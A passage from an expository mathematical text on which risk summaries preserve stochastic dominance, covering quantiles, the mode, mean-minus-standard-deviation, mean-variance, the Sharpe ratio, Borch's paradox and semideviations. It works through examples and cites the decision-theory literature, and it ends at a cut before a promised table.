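None of the three medians strictly preserves the order. The lower median is 1 for both A (a sure 1) and B (1 or 3 with equal chance), although B dominates A. The upper median is 3 for both B and C (a sure 3), although C dominates B. If a lottery pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, its only median is 2, and raising the 3 to 300 leaves the median unchanged.

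Choosing a median case by case can reverse the order. A lottery that pays 2 or 4 with equal chance strictly dominates B. Every number from 1 to 3 is a median of B, and every number from 2 to 4 is a median of the better lottery. Someone could therefore correctly report a median of 3 for B and 2 for the better lottery, which gives the dominated lottery the higher number. This can easily happen when two people use different conventions for choosing a median.

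Taking a fixed weighted average of the lower and upper medians avoids the problem. Always choosing the median closest to the mean also avoids it, if the mean is finite. That median is the middle value of the lower median, the mean and the upper median. Raising outcomes lowers none of these three, so it cannot lower their middle value.

### Every other quantile

Nothing in the proof depends on the level 1/2, so the lower and upper quantiles at any level p preserve the order too. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied people who choose the option with the highest quantile of utility at some fixed level, and worked out when dominance makes their preference strict. If X dominates Y, then X's p-quantile is strictly higher than Y's exactly when

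F_X(q_Y(p)) < p.

For B and A at p = 1/2, the left side is F_B(1) = 1/2, which is not below p, so the lower medians are equal. At p = 3/4, the left side is still 1/2, which is below p, so B's quantile (3) is higher than A's (1).

The order depends on the quantiles at every level, so no single quantile determines it. The lower median of lottery D (a sure 2) is higher than that of B, but B has the higher 3/4-quantile, so neither dominates the other.

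Manski considered the ties a defect and suggested breaking them with further quantiles. A person might compare medians first, then 3/4-quantiles, then 1/4-quantiles, and so on through a list of levels. If the list contains every fraction between 0 and 1, two lotteries with different distributions must have different quantiles at some level on it, because quantile functions are continuous from the left. If one lottery strictly dominates the other, it has the higher quantile at the first level where they differ, so the person prefers it.

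The resulting ranking respects strict dominance, but no summary can reproduce it. For each number m, a sure m and an even chance of m or m + 1 both have lower median m, but the second ranks higher by its 3/4-quantile. A summary would therefore have to leave an interval between its values for the two, and the intervals for different m could not overlap. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of m, and the number line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

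### Averages of quantiles

An average of quantiles with fixed, non-negative weights also preserves the order, because every quantile in it does. The mean is the equally weighted average of all the quantiles, since q(U) has the same distribution as X when U is uniform between 0 and 1. Two other averages are common:

- The **trimmed mean** leaves out the same share of probability at each end. With 10% off each end, it is the average of q(p) for p between 0.1 and 0.9.
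- **Expected shortfall** at level p is the average over the worst fraction p of outcomes, (1/p)∫₀ᵖ q(s) ds.

A lottery pays 0 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4. Its mean is 2.5. Its trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest 10% of the distribution, is (0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.15 × 6)/0.8 = 2.375. Its expected shortfall at level 1/2 is 1, because the worst half consists of 0 and 2 in equal parts.

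An average of quantiles is strictly order-preserving if it is finite and gives some weight to every interval of levels. If X's quantile is higher than Y's at one level, it is also higher at the levels just below, and those levels count towards the average. The mean meets this condition, and so does an equal mixture of the mean and the median. The trimmed mean and expected shortfall do not, because they give no weight to the top levels. For example, expected shortfall at level 1/2 is 1 for both A and B.

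The weights have to depend on a payout's rank, not its size. If we discard any payout above 10 as an outlier and average the rest, a lottery that pays 1, 2 or 9 with equal chance scores 4. Raising the 9 to 11 improves the lottery but lowers its score to 1.5.

The same mistake can occur with expected shortfall if we calculate it as the average of all payouts at or below the quantile. Suppose Y pays 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 with probability 0.6. Its lower median is 10, so this calculation includes every payout and gives 6. If we raise some of the 10s to 11, the lottery might pay 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.1 and 11 with probability 0.5. The lower median is still 10, but the calculation now omits the 11s and gives 2. True expected shortfall at level 1/2 is 2 for both lotteries.

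Second-order dominance compares expected shortfall at every level, just as first-order dominance compares quantiles at every level. (Laeven and colleagues state this for averages over the highest outcomes, and reversing the number line gives the version here.) Expected shortfall at any one level therefore never rises when a lottery becomes riskier without a higher mean, but the median can rise.

### Summaries that need only a ranking of outcomes

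Unlike the mean, quantiles commute with every strictly increasing, continuous transformation h. If q(p) is the p-quantile of X, then the p-quantile of h(X) is h(q(p)), because h(X) is at most h(t) exactly when X is at most t. Suppose a lottery pays 1, 10 or 100 with equal chance. The median payoff is 10, and the median of the payoff's base-10 logarithm is log 10 = 1. The mean payoff is 37, whose logarithm is about 1.57, but the mean of the logarithm is 1.

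Manski states the result for every strictly increasing transformation, which is slightly too broad. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let h add 1 to any payout of 1/2 or more. The lower median of X is 1/2 and h(1/2) = 1.5, but the lower median of h(X) is still 1/2. For the result to hold for lower quantiles, h must also be continuous from the left.

Choosing by a quantile therefore requires only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, recommends the rule for outcomes such as careers or letter grades, which have an order but no natural distances between them. Suppose one course gives a B for sure, and another gives an A with probability 0.4 and a C with probability 0.6. The lower median is B for the first course and C for the second, however we score the grades. If A, B and C count as 4, 3 and 2, the first course also has the higher mean, 3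 against 2.8. If an A counts as 10 instead, the second course has the higher mean, 5.2 against 3.

The midpoint of the medians doesn't have this property. For lottery B the midpoint is 2, but if we square the payouts, it becomes 5 instead of 2² = 4. The chance of exceeding a fixed threshold needs only a ranking of the outcomes, provided we relabel the threshold along with them, but it is a probability, not a typical outcome.

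### The mode

The mode, or most likely payout, also needs only a ranking when a lottery has finitely many payouts. Relabelling the payouts in the same order leaves their probabilities alone. But the mode does not preserve the order:

| Payout | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| After raising every 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

The second lottery strictly dominates the first but has a lower mode. Raising the worst payout to equal the middle one made the middle payout more likely than the best. A summary that depends on where probability is most concentrated can fall when an improvement shifts that concentration.

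### Which summaries commute and preserve the order?

The mode commutes with strictly increasing transformations but does not preserve the order. *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers 2009) shows that quantiles are the only summaries that have both properties and satisfy a continuity condition. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri 2021) gives the full statement for bounded lotteries. One version of the continuity condition yields the lower quantiles and the other yields the upper quantiles, with the minimum and maximum as extreme cases.

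Let S be a summary that preserves the order and commutes with every strictly increasing continuous function whose range is all real numbers.

If a lottery has two payouts, x and a higher one, y, some such function leaves both unchanged and moves every other number. Applying it doesn't change the lottery, so S can't change either, which means that S is either x or y. Which one depends only on the probability of x, because a suitable function can turn any pair of payouts into any other pair. As that probability rises, the lottery gets worse, so S can switch from y to x but never back. We call the probability at which it switches λ.

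Now take any lottery X with payouts between a and b, and any t between them:

- If F(t) < λ, X dominates a lottery that pays a with probability F(t) and t otherwise. S gives that lottery its higher payout, t, so S(X) ≥ t.
- If F(t) > λ, a lottery that pays t with probability F(t) and b otherwise dominates X. S gives that lottery its lower payout, t, so S(X) ≤ t.

So S(X) lies between the lower and upper λ-quantiles. These are usually equal, and when they differ, the continuity condition determines which one S(X) equals.

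*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) reduced the list to a single condition, that a summary must commute with every continuous function that never falls, including functions with flat stretches. Order preservation and continuity then follow. The mode fails this condition because flat stretches are allowed. For example, the function that raises every number below 2 to 2 turns the first lottery in the table into the second. It leaves the first lottery's mode at 3, but the second lottery's mode is 2.

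The condition cannot be made much stronger. Fadina and colleagues show that no summary satisfies it if the functions need not be continuous. Suppose a lottery X has a continuous distribution, and compare two functions, one that equals 1 at S(X) and above and one that equals 1 only above S(X), with both equal to 0 elsewhere. The two transformed lotteries have the same distribution, so S must give them the same number. But if S commuted with both functions, it would give 1 for the first lottery and 0 for the second.

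We can single out the median by also requiring that changing the sign of every payout only changes the sign of the summary, so that it doesn't matter whether accounts list profits or losses. Changing the sign turns a p-quantile into a (1 − p)-quantile, so only p = 1/2 meets this requirement. Fadina and colleagues prove this for lotteries whose possible payouts have no gaps, which have a unique median. With gaps, the lower median doesn't meet the requirement. It is 1 for lottery B, but changing the sign of B's payouts makes it −3 instead of −1. The whole interval of medians does meet the requirement, since [1, 3] becomes [−3, −1]. The working paper *Quantiles and Medians* had also used a change of sign to arrive at a generalised median.

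### Quantiles whose level depends on the outcome

Ordinary quantiles belong to a wider family of summaries that preserve the order but need not commute with transformations. An ordinary p-quantile is the smallest t at which F(t) is at least p. A *Λ-quantile* replaces p with a level Λ(t) that can vary with t. It always preserves the order, because if X dominates Y, F_Y(t) is at least Λ(t) wherever F_X(t) is, so Y's Λ-quantile cannot be larger than X's.

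Suppose the required level is 3/4 for t up to 10, and 1/4 above that. The Λ-quantile is then the middle value of the 1/4-quantile, 10 and the 3/4-quantile. It is 10 for a lottery with lower and upper quartiles 4 and 20, and 12 for one with quartiles 12 and 20. Doubling the payouts of the first lottery leaves its Λ-quantile at 10, so the Λ-quantile does not always scale with the payouts.

Bellini and Peri give an example from finance, in which the outcomes are losses. A risk manager starts with a rough figure for how much capital to hold. The manager raises the figure to the 95% quantile of losses if it is below that quantile, lowers it to the 99% quantile if it is above that one, and otherwise keeps it.

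Λ-quantiles with a level that never rises are *local*, meaning that rearranging probability entirely above or entirely below the reported value does not change that value. Bellini and Peri prove that, given a continuity condition, these Λ-quantiles are the only local, order-preserving summaries that assign each sure payment its own value.

*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the same family from a different starting point. Any two lotteries have a smallest lottery that dominates both. For B and D, this lottery pays 2 or 3 with equal chance. Its lower median is 2, the larger of B and D's lower medians (1 and 2). The mean does not behave this way, since B and D both have mean 2 but the new lottery has mean 2.5.

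Suppose a summary S gives the smallest lottery that dominates both X and Y the larger of the values S(X) and S(Y). Then S preserves the order, because if X dominates Y, that smallest lottery is X itself, so S(X) is at least as large as S(Y). Chambers and colleagues also require S to give the largest lottery that both X and Y dominate the smaller of the two values, to be continuous, and to give different sure payments different values. The only summaries that meet all these conditions are Λ-quantiles and increasing transformations of them.

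The economist Hervé Moulin had found the same formulas in 1980, as the only voting rules that are efficient, treat voters alike and give nobody a reason to misreport what they want. Rostek illustrates the last property with a poll on how dense a highway network should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the government will use the average answer, people exaggerate. With 25 citizens whose ideal densities are uniformly distributed, anyone who wants more than 0.52 does best to answer 1, and anyone who wants less than 0.48 does best to answer 0. If the government will use the median answer, exaggerating gains nothing, because moving an answer further from the median on the same side doesn't change the median.

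### What a quantile leaves out

Rostek's axioms describe a person's choices without assuming any probabilities. The central one says that every option has a *pivotal* event. Changing the option's outcomes in other events doesn't affect how the person ranks it, as long as outcomes better than the pivotal one don't become worse than it, or vice versa. Suppose a stall earns 9 in sun (30%), 5 under cloud (40%) and 0 in a storm (30%). For someone who chooses by the median, cloud is pivotal, so losing 1,000 in a storm instead of earning 0 wouldn't change how they rank the stall.

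Rostek derives both the quantile level and the probabilities the person acts on from five axioms. The probabilities are unique unless the level is 0 or 1. At those extremes the person looks only at the worst or the best outcome, so their choices reveal little about the probabilities. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* extends the approach to decisions over time and shows that a person can follow such a rule consistently from one period to the next.

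The main drawback of choosing by the median is that it ignores how bad the worst half of outcomes is. Suppose an option pays 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 10,000 with probability 0.01. Its median is 100, so it ranks above a sure 99, even though its mean is −1. The ranking would be the same if the loss were ten million, or if its probability were 0.49. This ranking is consistent with first-order dominance, because neither option dominates the other.

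A lower quantile still ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. The 5% quantile is also 100, because the disaster has only a 1% chance. Expected shortfall at 5% is (0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.04 × 100)/0.05 = −1,920, and it keeps falling as the possible loss grows.

Adding risk can also raise a quantile. Suppose a gamble that loses 2 with probability 1/3 and gains 1 with probability 2/3 is added to a sure 2. The gamble has mean zero, so no one who dislikes risk prefers the result to the sure 2. But the result pays 0 or 3, and its median is 3. A mean-zero gamble of this kind can raise the quantile at any level strictly between 0 and 1, if the chance of loss is below that level. For example, a gamble that loses 24 with probability 0.04 and gains 1 otherwise has mean zero, and adding it to a sure payment raises the 5% quantile by 1.

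People who choose by quantiles differ in how much risk they accept. Manski calls one lottery riskier than another if its distribution function crosses the other's once, from above. By this definition B is riskier than D. People who use a level up to 1/2 prefer D, and those who use a higher level prefer B. In general, if someone who uses one level prefers the safer lottery of such a pair, nobody who uses a lower level prefers the riskier one. Rostek therefore treats the level as a measure of aversion to *downside* risk. This measure only compares people, though. Even someone who uses a very low level will sometimes pay to take on risk, as the zero-mean gambles show.

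Rostek advises against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters, because they do not capture the value of diversification. Suppose a loan of 100 earns 5 with probability 0.96 and loses all 100 with probability 0.04. If a lender puts 100 into one loan, the 5% quantile is a gain of 5. If the lender splits it equally between two independent borrowers, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, and the 5% quantile is a loss of 47.5. The mean gain is 0.8 either way. The single loan has the better 5% quantile, but its expected shortfall at 5% is worse, at about −79 against −49 for the split.

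## Does the standard deviation preserve the order, alone or subtracted from the mean?

The standard deviation does not preserve the order, whether we treat a higher value as better or a lower one. Subtracting it from the mean does not preserve the order either, because however small its weight, some lottery scores lower than one it dominates. The variance has the same defect, but subtracting a measure that counts only shortfalls below the mean preserves the order if its weight is at most one.

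The *variance* is the mean squared distance of the payouts from the mean, and the *standard deviation* σ is its square root. Lotteries A (a sure 1), B (1 or 3 with equal chance) and C (a sure 3) have standard deviations 0, 1 and 0. B dominates A and has a higher standard deviation, but C dominates B and has a lower one. So neither σ nor −σ preserves the order.

When a payout x with probability p rises slightly, the variance changes at the rate 2p(x − μ), where μ is the mean. Raising a payout below the mean brings it closer to the mean and lowers the variance, while raising one above the mean increases the variance. Raising every payout by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged, although the new lottery strictly dominates the old one.

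### Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean

People who want a high mean and little risk often score a lottery as μ − λσ, where the positive number λ is the amount of mean they would give up to remove one unit of standard deviation. Suppose a free ticket pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It strictly dominates a sure 0. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its score is

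p − λ√(p(1 − p)).

A sure 0 scores 0. The ticket scores less than that if p < λ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by √p and squaring gives p < λ²(1 − p), or

p < λ²/(1 + λ²).

| λ | The ticket scores below a sure 0 if p is under | Lowest score | Value of p at the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.059 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.207 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.618 | 0.276 |

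Someone who follows this rule with λ = 1 would pay up to 0.207 to get rid of a ticket with a 14.6% chance of winning 1, even though the ticket cannot lose. A larger prize doesn't make the score positive, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. With λ = 0.1, a free 0.5% chance of a million has a negative score, so the rule ranks it below receiving nothing.

A smaller λ narrows the range of failures but never eliminates it, because when p is small the standard deviation is close to √p, which is much larger than the mean, p. At p = 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 100 times the mean. Adding λσ instead of subtracting it also fails, because a lottery that pays 0 with a small probability and otherwise 1 then scores above a sure 1.

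A more complicated formula cannot fix this. Suppose a summary depends only on the mean and standard deviation, preserves the order and gives each sure payment its own value. Take any lottery with mean μ and standard deviation σ > 0, and any number m below μ. Now consider a second lottery that pays m with probability 1 − p and m + (μ − m)/p with probability p. Its mean is μ, and its standard deviation is

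(μ − m)√((1 − p)/p).

This takes every positive value as p varies, so we can choose p to make it equal σ. The second lottery then has the same score as the first. It also dominates a sure payoff of m, so both scores are at least m. Since this holds for every m below μ, the score is at least μ. The same argument in reverse, with a lottery that never pays more than some number above μ, gives a score of at most μ. The summary is therefore the mean. The standard deviation can still break ties between lotteries with equal means, since neither of two such lotteries dominates the other.

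### Subtracting the variance

If we subtract λσ² instead, the size of the prize matters, because the variance grows with its square. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, consider a fair coin that pays x on heads and nothing on tails. With λ = 1, the score is

x/2 − x²/4.

It rises to 0.25 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and is −20 at x = 10, even though each increase in the prize gives a lottery that dominates the previous one. The fall starts at x = 1/λ, so a smaller λ delays it but doesn't prevent it.

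For lotteries in general, slightly raising a payout x with probability p changes the score at the rate

p(1 − 2λ(x − μ)).

This is negative when x is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. The lotteries with no payouts above that limit form what *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) calls the *domain of monotonicity*. Within it, the mean minus λ times the variance preserves the order.

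Their example of a failure starts with a lottery that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance. Raising the 4 to 5 raises the mean from 2.5 to 2.75 and the variance from 1.25 to 2.1875, so with λ = 1 the score drops from 1.25 to 0.5625. The limit here is 0.5 above the mean, and the 4 was already 1.5 above the mean.

### The ratio of mean to standard deviation

Investors also compare funds by the *Sharpe ratio*, μ/σ, with returns measured relative to a safe investment. It has no λ to choose, but it can also fall when a lottery improves. For B the ratio is 2/1 = 2. If we raise B's higher payout from 3 to 5, the mean becomes 3, the standard deviation becomes 2, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If the higher payout is k, the ratio is (k + 1)/(k − 1), which falls towards 1 as k grows.

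As a result, a fund manager can sometimes improve the ratio by giving money away. Suppose a fund's return relative to the safe investment is −1 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so the ratio is 1.33. If the fund improves so that it returns −1 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.8 and 11 with probability 0.1, the ratio drops to 0.58. A manager who then gave away any return above 1.29 would raise the ratio to 1.35.

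Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone*, works out when investors can set money aside in this way and still improve the balance of mean and variance in what they keep. The paper also analyses the *monotone hull* of the Sharpe ratio, the highest ratio we can reach by giving away part of the payout. The hull cannot fall when payouts rise, because we can give away the increase and still reach any ratio we could reach before. In the example, the hull rises from 1.33 to 1.35. But it is infinite for every lottery whose lowest payout is positive, such as B, because we can give away enough to leave a sure gain.

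### Borch's paradox

The economist Harry Markowitz introduced mean-variance analysis for choosing investments in 1952, and it became the standard approach in finance. Textbooks illustrate it with *indifference curves*, each of which joins the combinations of mean and standard deviation that an investor finds equally good. In 1969 the insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that such curves cannot exist.

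Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate the argument with an investor who is indifferent between any lottery with mean 10 and standard deviation 15 and any lottery with mean 20 and standard deviation 25. A lottery that pays 25 or −5 with equal chance is of the first kind, and one that pays 45 or −5 with equal chance is of the second. The second lottery is better because it differs only in having a larger prize.

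Borch gave formulas for building such a pair from almost any two points on a supposed indifference curve. To see where they come from, consider a lottery that pays y with probability p and a lower amount x otherwise. Its mean is x + p(y − x) and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) (y − x), so

μ = x + σ√(p/(1 − p)).

If we hold x and p fixed and raise y, the lottery moves up a straight line that starts at mean x and standard deviation 0. If one point on an indifference curve has both a higher mean and a higher standard deviation than another, the straight line through them determines x and p, and the upper point has the larger y. Its lottery therefore strictly dominates the other. In the example, the line has slope 1 and starts at mean −5, so p = 1/2 and x = −5.

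The score μ − λσ is constant along lines of slope λ, and a line of that slope corresponds to p = λ²/(1 + λ²), the same threshold as for the free ticket. With λ = 1, Johnstone and Lindley's lotteries both score −5. With any larger λ, the dominated lottery scores higher.

### Replies to Borch

Johnstone and Lindley think that Borch's conclusion is too strong. Borch's argument shows that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between *every* pair of lotteries with two given combinations of mean and standard deviation. Indifference curves can still make sense for a restricted set of lotteries, and most defences of mean-variance analysis involve such a restriction.

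In 1977 David Baron pointed out that, within expected utility theory, choosing by mean and variance alone implies a quadratic utility function,

u(x) = 2ax − x²,

whose expected value is 2aμ − μ² − σ². This function rises until x = a and then falls, so the investor would rather have a than anything more. Someone who is indifferent between the lotteries in the example must have u(25) = u(45), and therefore a = 35. The paradox disappears if no lottery can pay more than a.

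Baron's restriction has to apply to every possible payout. Some textbooks require only that the *mean* be below a, but that isn't enough, because the lottery that pays 45 or −5 has a mean of only 20. Johnstone and Lindley observe that the restriction is especially awkward because it excludes large gains, which may be what the investor cares about most.

In 1969, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed a different remedy, which was to discard every dominated option and then apply mean-variance analysis to the rest. This prevents anyone from choosing a dominated option, but it can make choices inconsistent. Suppose an investor scores lotteries by μ − 0.03σ². A lottery that pays 25 or −5 with equal probability scores 3.25, and one that pays 45 or −5 with equal probability scores 1.25. Offered only the first lottery and a sure 2, the investor takes the lottery. If we add the second lottery, the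 first is discarded because the second dominates it, and the investor takes the sure 2. Adding an option that the investor doesn't choose has changed the choice. The pairwise choices also form a cycle, as they do when dominated options are discarded in prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed.

### Normal lotteries

Baron and John Chipman also defended mean-variance analysis for normal lotteries. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and standard deviation, so expected utility can depend on nothing else. For the utility function 1 − exp(−κx), with κ > 0, ranking normal lotteries by expected utility is the same as ranking them by

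μ − κσ²/2.

Among normal lotteries, the score never conflicts with dominance, because one can dominate another only if their standard deviations are equal. The dominating lottery then has the higher mean, and so the higher score for any λ. The same holds for μ − λσ.

This is only weak support for either score, since dominance ranks so few pairs of normal lotteries. For example, with λ = 12, the score μ − λσ is −20 for a normal lottery with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and −12 for one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draw from the first would almost certainly exceed an independent draw from the second, but the first does not dominate the second, so scoring the second higher is consistent with dominance.

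Nor does every plausible set of indifference curves come from a utility function. Chipman showed that if V(σ, μ) is the expected utility of a normal lottery, then

(1/σ) ∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂μ².

The straight indifference lines of μ − λσ do not satisfy this condition for any positive λ. If V were an increasing function h of μ − λσ, the left side would be −λh′/σ and the right side would be h″. Along an indifference line, h′ and h″ are constant but σ varies, so the two sides could be equal everywhere only if h′ were zero.

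Mixtures are a more practical problem. If a chance event decides which of two normal lotteries we get, the overall lottery is usually not normal. Chipman and Baron replied that an investor who dislikes risk would rather divide the money between two assets than let chance pick one of them, and that a portfolio of jointly normal assets is itself normal. But some assets are already mixtures, such as Johnstone and Lindley's example of a firm whose cash flow depends on a lawsuit. Suppose the cash flow is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the firm acquires an independent 10% chance of winning 10 in court. The new cash flow strictly dominates the old one, but it has mean 1 and standard deviation about 3.16. With λ = 1, the firm's score falls from −1 to −2.16.

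### Symmetric lotteries

A lottery is symmetric if its payouts above the mean mirror those below it. For symmetric lotteries, μ − λσ preserves the order for every λ up to 1, and strictly for λ below 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, prove this for second-order dominance. It also holds for first-order dominance, because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance.

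A direct proof for first-order dominance uses ordered copies. Suppose X dominates Y, and build the copies X′ = q_X(U) and Y′ = q_Y(U) from one uniform number U. Let W = X′ − Y′, which is never negative. By symmetry, the values of W at U and at 1 − U add up to twice its mean m, so W always lies between 0 and 2m. Its standard deviation is therefore at most m. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so

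σ_X ≤ σ_Y + m = σ_Y + μ_X − μ_Y.

Rearranging gives μ_X − σ_X ≥ μ_Y − σ_Y. The result also holds for a smaller λ, because it puts less weight on any increase in standard deviation.

The limit of 1 on λ cannot be raised. A lottery that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance strictly dominates one that pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. The first has a mean and standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean and standard deviation of 1. Their scores are equal at λ = 1, and the dominated lottery scores higher at any larger λ.

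### Lotteries with a limited top payout

Free tickets with a small p break the rule because their prize is many standard deviations above the mean. If we limit how far above the mean a payout can be, small values of λ are safe. Suppose X dominates Y and no payout of X is more than h standard deviations above its mean. Take ordered copies again, with W = X′ − Y′. Since a correlation is at most 1,

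σ_X σ_Y ≥ E[(X′ − μ_X)(Y′ − μ_Y)] = σ_X² − E[(X′ − μ_X)W].

Dividing by σ_X and rearranging gives

σ_X − σ_Y ≤ E[W(X′ − μ_X)/σ_X] ≤ hE[W] = h(μ_X − μ_Y).

So μ − λσ is at least as high for X as for Y whenever λ is at most 1/h. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the corresponding result for second-order dominance when both lotteries satisfy the limit.

With h = 3, for example, λ can be as high as 1/3. The ticket formula gives the same limit, because λ = 1/3 fails only when p is below 0.1, which is when the prize is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean.

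This result covers portfolios that investors evaluate using past data. With n equally likely scenarios, no payout can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With 60 months of returns, subtracting λ standard deviations from the mean therefore preserves the order for every λ up to about 0.13.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use their result to explain why mean-variance analysis and second-order dominance often select similar portfolios in practice. Porter and Gaumnitz found this similarity in 1972 for more than 900 portfolios of American stocks. The main difference was that mean-variance analysis kept some portfolios with low mean and low variance that second-order dominance eliminated. An investor with a high λ would choose those portfolios.

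### Counting only shortfalls

The standard deviation penalises payouts above the mean as well as those below it. A *semideviation* counts only shortfalls below the mean. The two most common are:

- The **absolute semideviation** is the average shortfall, E[max(μ − X, 0)], where payouts above the mean count as a shortfall of zero. It is half the mean absolute distance from the mean.
- The **standard semideviation** is the square root of the average squared shortfall, √E[max(μ − X, 0)²].

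The mean minus λ times either semideviation strictly preserves the order for every λ from 0 to 1, if both the mean and the semideviation are finite. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that this difference also respects second-order dominance.

For the lottery that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, the standard semideviation is 0.79. Raising the 4 to 5 increases it to 0.95, because the mean rises and leaves the low payouts further below it. But the mean rises by more than the semideviation does, so the mean minus the standard semideviation goes up from 1.71 to 1.80.

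The general proof again uses ordered copies, with X′ = Y′ + W and W never negative. Write D for either semideviation. The shortfall of a sum below its mean is never more than the sum of the separate shortfalls, so D(X) ≤ D(Y) + D(W). Since W is never negative, it can never fall short of its mean by more than E[W], and so D(W) ≤ E[W]. Therefore

D(X) − D(Y) ≤ E[W] = μ_X − μ_Y.

Rearranging gives μ_X − D(X) ≥ μ_Y − D(Y). If X strictly dominates Y, then W is sometimes positive, so D(W) is strictly less than E[W] and the inequality is strict.

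The proof uses only a few properties of D. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, study measures of spread that depend only on the distribution, ignore added constants, are positive for every risky lottery, scale with the payouts and satisfy D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y). Their results, restated for gains instead of losses, imply that μ − λD preserves the order exactly when

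λD ≤ mean − lowest payout

for every lottery. The condition is necessary because every lottery dominates a sure payment of its own lowest payout. It is sufficient because it gives λD(W) ≤ E[W], and the rest of the proof then works as before.

The standard deviation fails this test for every positive λ. The free ticket's mean is p above its lowest payout, and its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times that gap. This multiple grows without limit as p approaches 0. The half mean difference, on which the Gini coefficient is based, passes the test at λ = 1.

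Han and colleagues also allow a penalty g(D) that is not proportional to D. If D itself passes the test, g can be any increasing function that starts at zero and never rises faster than D. For example, the penalty could be zero up to one unit of semideviation and equal to the excess beyond that.

### Why the weight cannot exceed one

The free ticket also shows why the limit on λ is sharp. Its absolute semideviation is p(1 − p) and its standard semideviation is p√(1 − p). For small p, both are almost as large as the mean, p. With a weight of λ > 1, the ticket scores below a sure 0 if

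- p < 1 − 1/λ, for the absolute semideviation;
- p < 1 − 1/λ², for the standard semideviation.

At λ = 1.1, these limits are about 0.09 and 0.17. At λ = 2, they are 0.5 and 0.75. Both limits fall to zero as λ falls to 1, but the limit for the full standard deviation is still 0.5 at λ = 1.

The limit applies to the standard semideviation, not to its square, the *semivariance*. Subtracting any positive multiple of the semivariance from the mean can reverse the order when payouts are large. Suppose a coin pays k on heads and nothing on tails. Its mean is k/2 and its semivariance is k²/8, so with a weight of 0.1 its score is negative for every k above 40. A certain payout of zero then scores higher than the coin, even though the coin dominates it.

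### Semideviations and second-order dominance

For the absolute semideviation, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's proof for second-order dominance is also short. Let S(t) = E[max(t − X, 0)] be the expected amount by which a lottery falls short of a target t. X second-order dominates Y exactly when S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every t, and this implies μ_X ≥ μ_Y. The absolute semideviation is S at the lottery's own mean. Raising the target by one unit raises S by at most one unit, so

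S_X(μ_X) ≤ S_X(μ_Y) + μ_X − μ_Y ≤ S_Y(μ_Y) + μ_X − μ_Y.

For the standard semideviation they compare areas, because the semivariance is twice the area under S up to the mean.

The absolute semideviation is a rather coarse measure of risk. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare an even chance of −20 or 20 with a lottery that pays −1,000 or 1,000 with probability 1% each and otherwise 0. Both have mean 0 and absolute semideviation 10, so they tie at every λ, even though the ±20 lottery second-order dominates the other. Their standard semideviations differ, at about 14 and 100. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński suggest breaking ties by choosing the lottery with the smaller standard deviation.

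In *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001) extend the result to semideviations of every order. The semideviation of order k is the kth root of the average kth power of the shortfall, so a larger k gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The mean minus this semideviation always respects first- and second-order dominance. If a lottery has a lowest payout, this difference approaches that payout as k grows.

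### Monotone versions of mean-variance

Instead of replacing the variance, Maccheroni and colleagues change the score only where it goes wrong. Their *monotone mean-variance* score equals the ordinary score, μ − λσ², for lotteries in the domain of monotonicity. For any other lottery, they cap the high payouts and score the capped lottery. The cap is the target κ at which the expected shortfall is

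E[max(κ − X, 0)] = 1/(2λ).

For the lottery that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, with λ = 1, the cap is 2.5. The capped lottery pays 1, 2, 2.5 or 2.5, and its score is 2 − 0.375 = 1.625. Raising the 4 to 5 changes neither the capped lottery nor its score.

The new score is never lower than the ordinary mean-variance score. Among the scores that agree with mean-variance on the domain of monotonicity and never fall when payouts rise, it is the lowest and the closest to the ordinary score. A more recent paper, *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, relates the highest score an investor can achieve to the monotone version of the Sharpe ratio.

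The change can greatly affect investment decisions. In one of Maccheroni and colleagues' examples, an investor with λ = 5 divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset has five possible returns, and the best has probability 10%. The table shows the percentage of wealth the investor puts into the risky asset when only the best return varies. Amounts above 100% involve borrowing.

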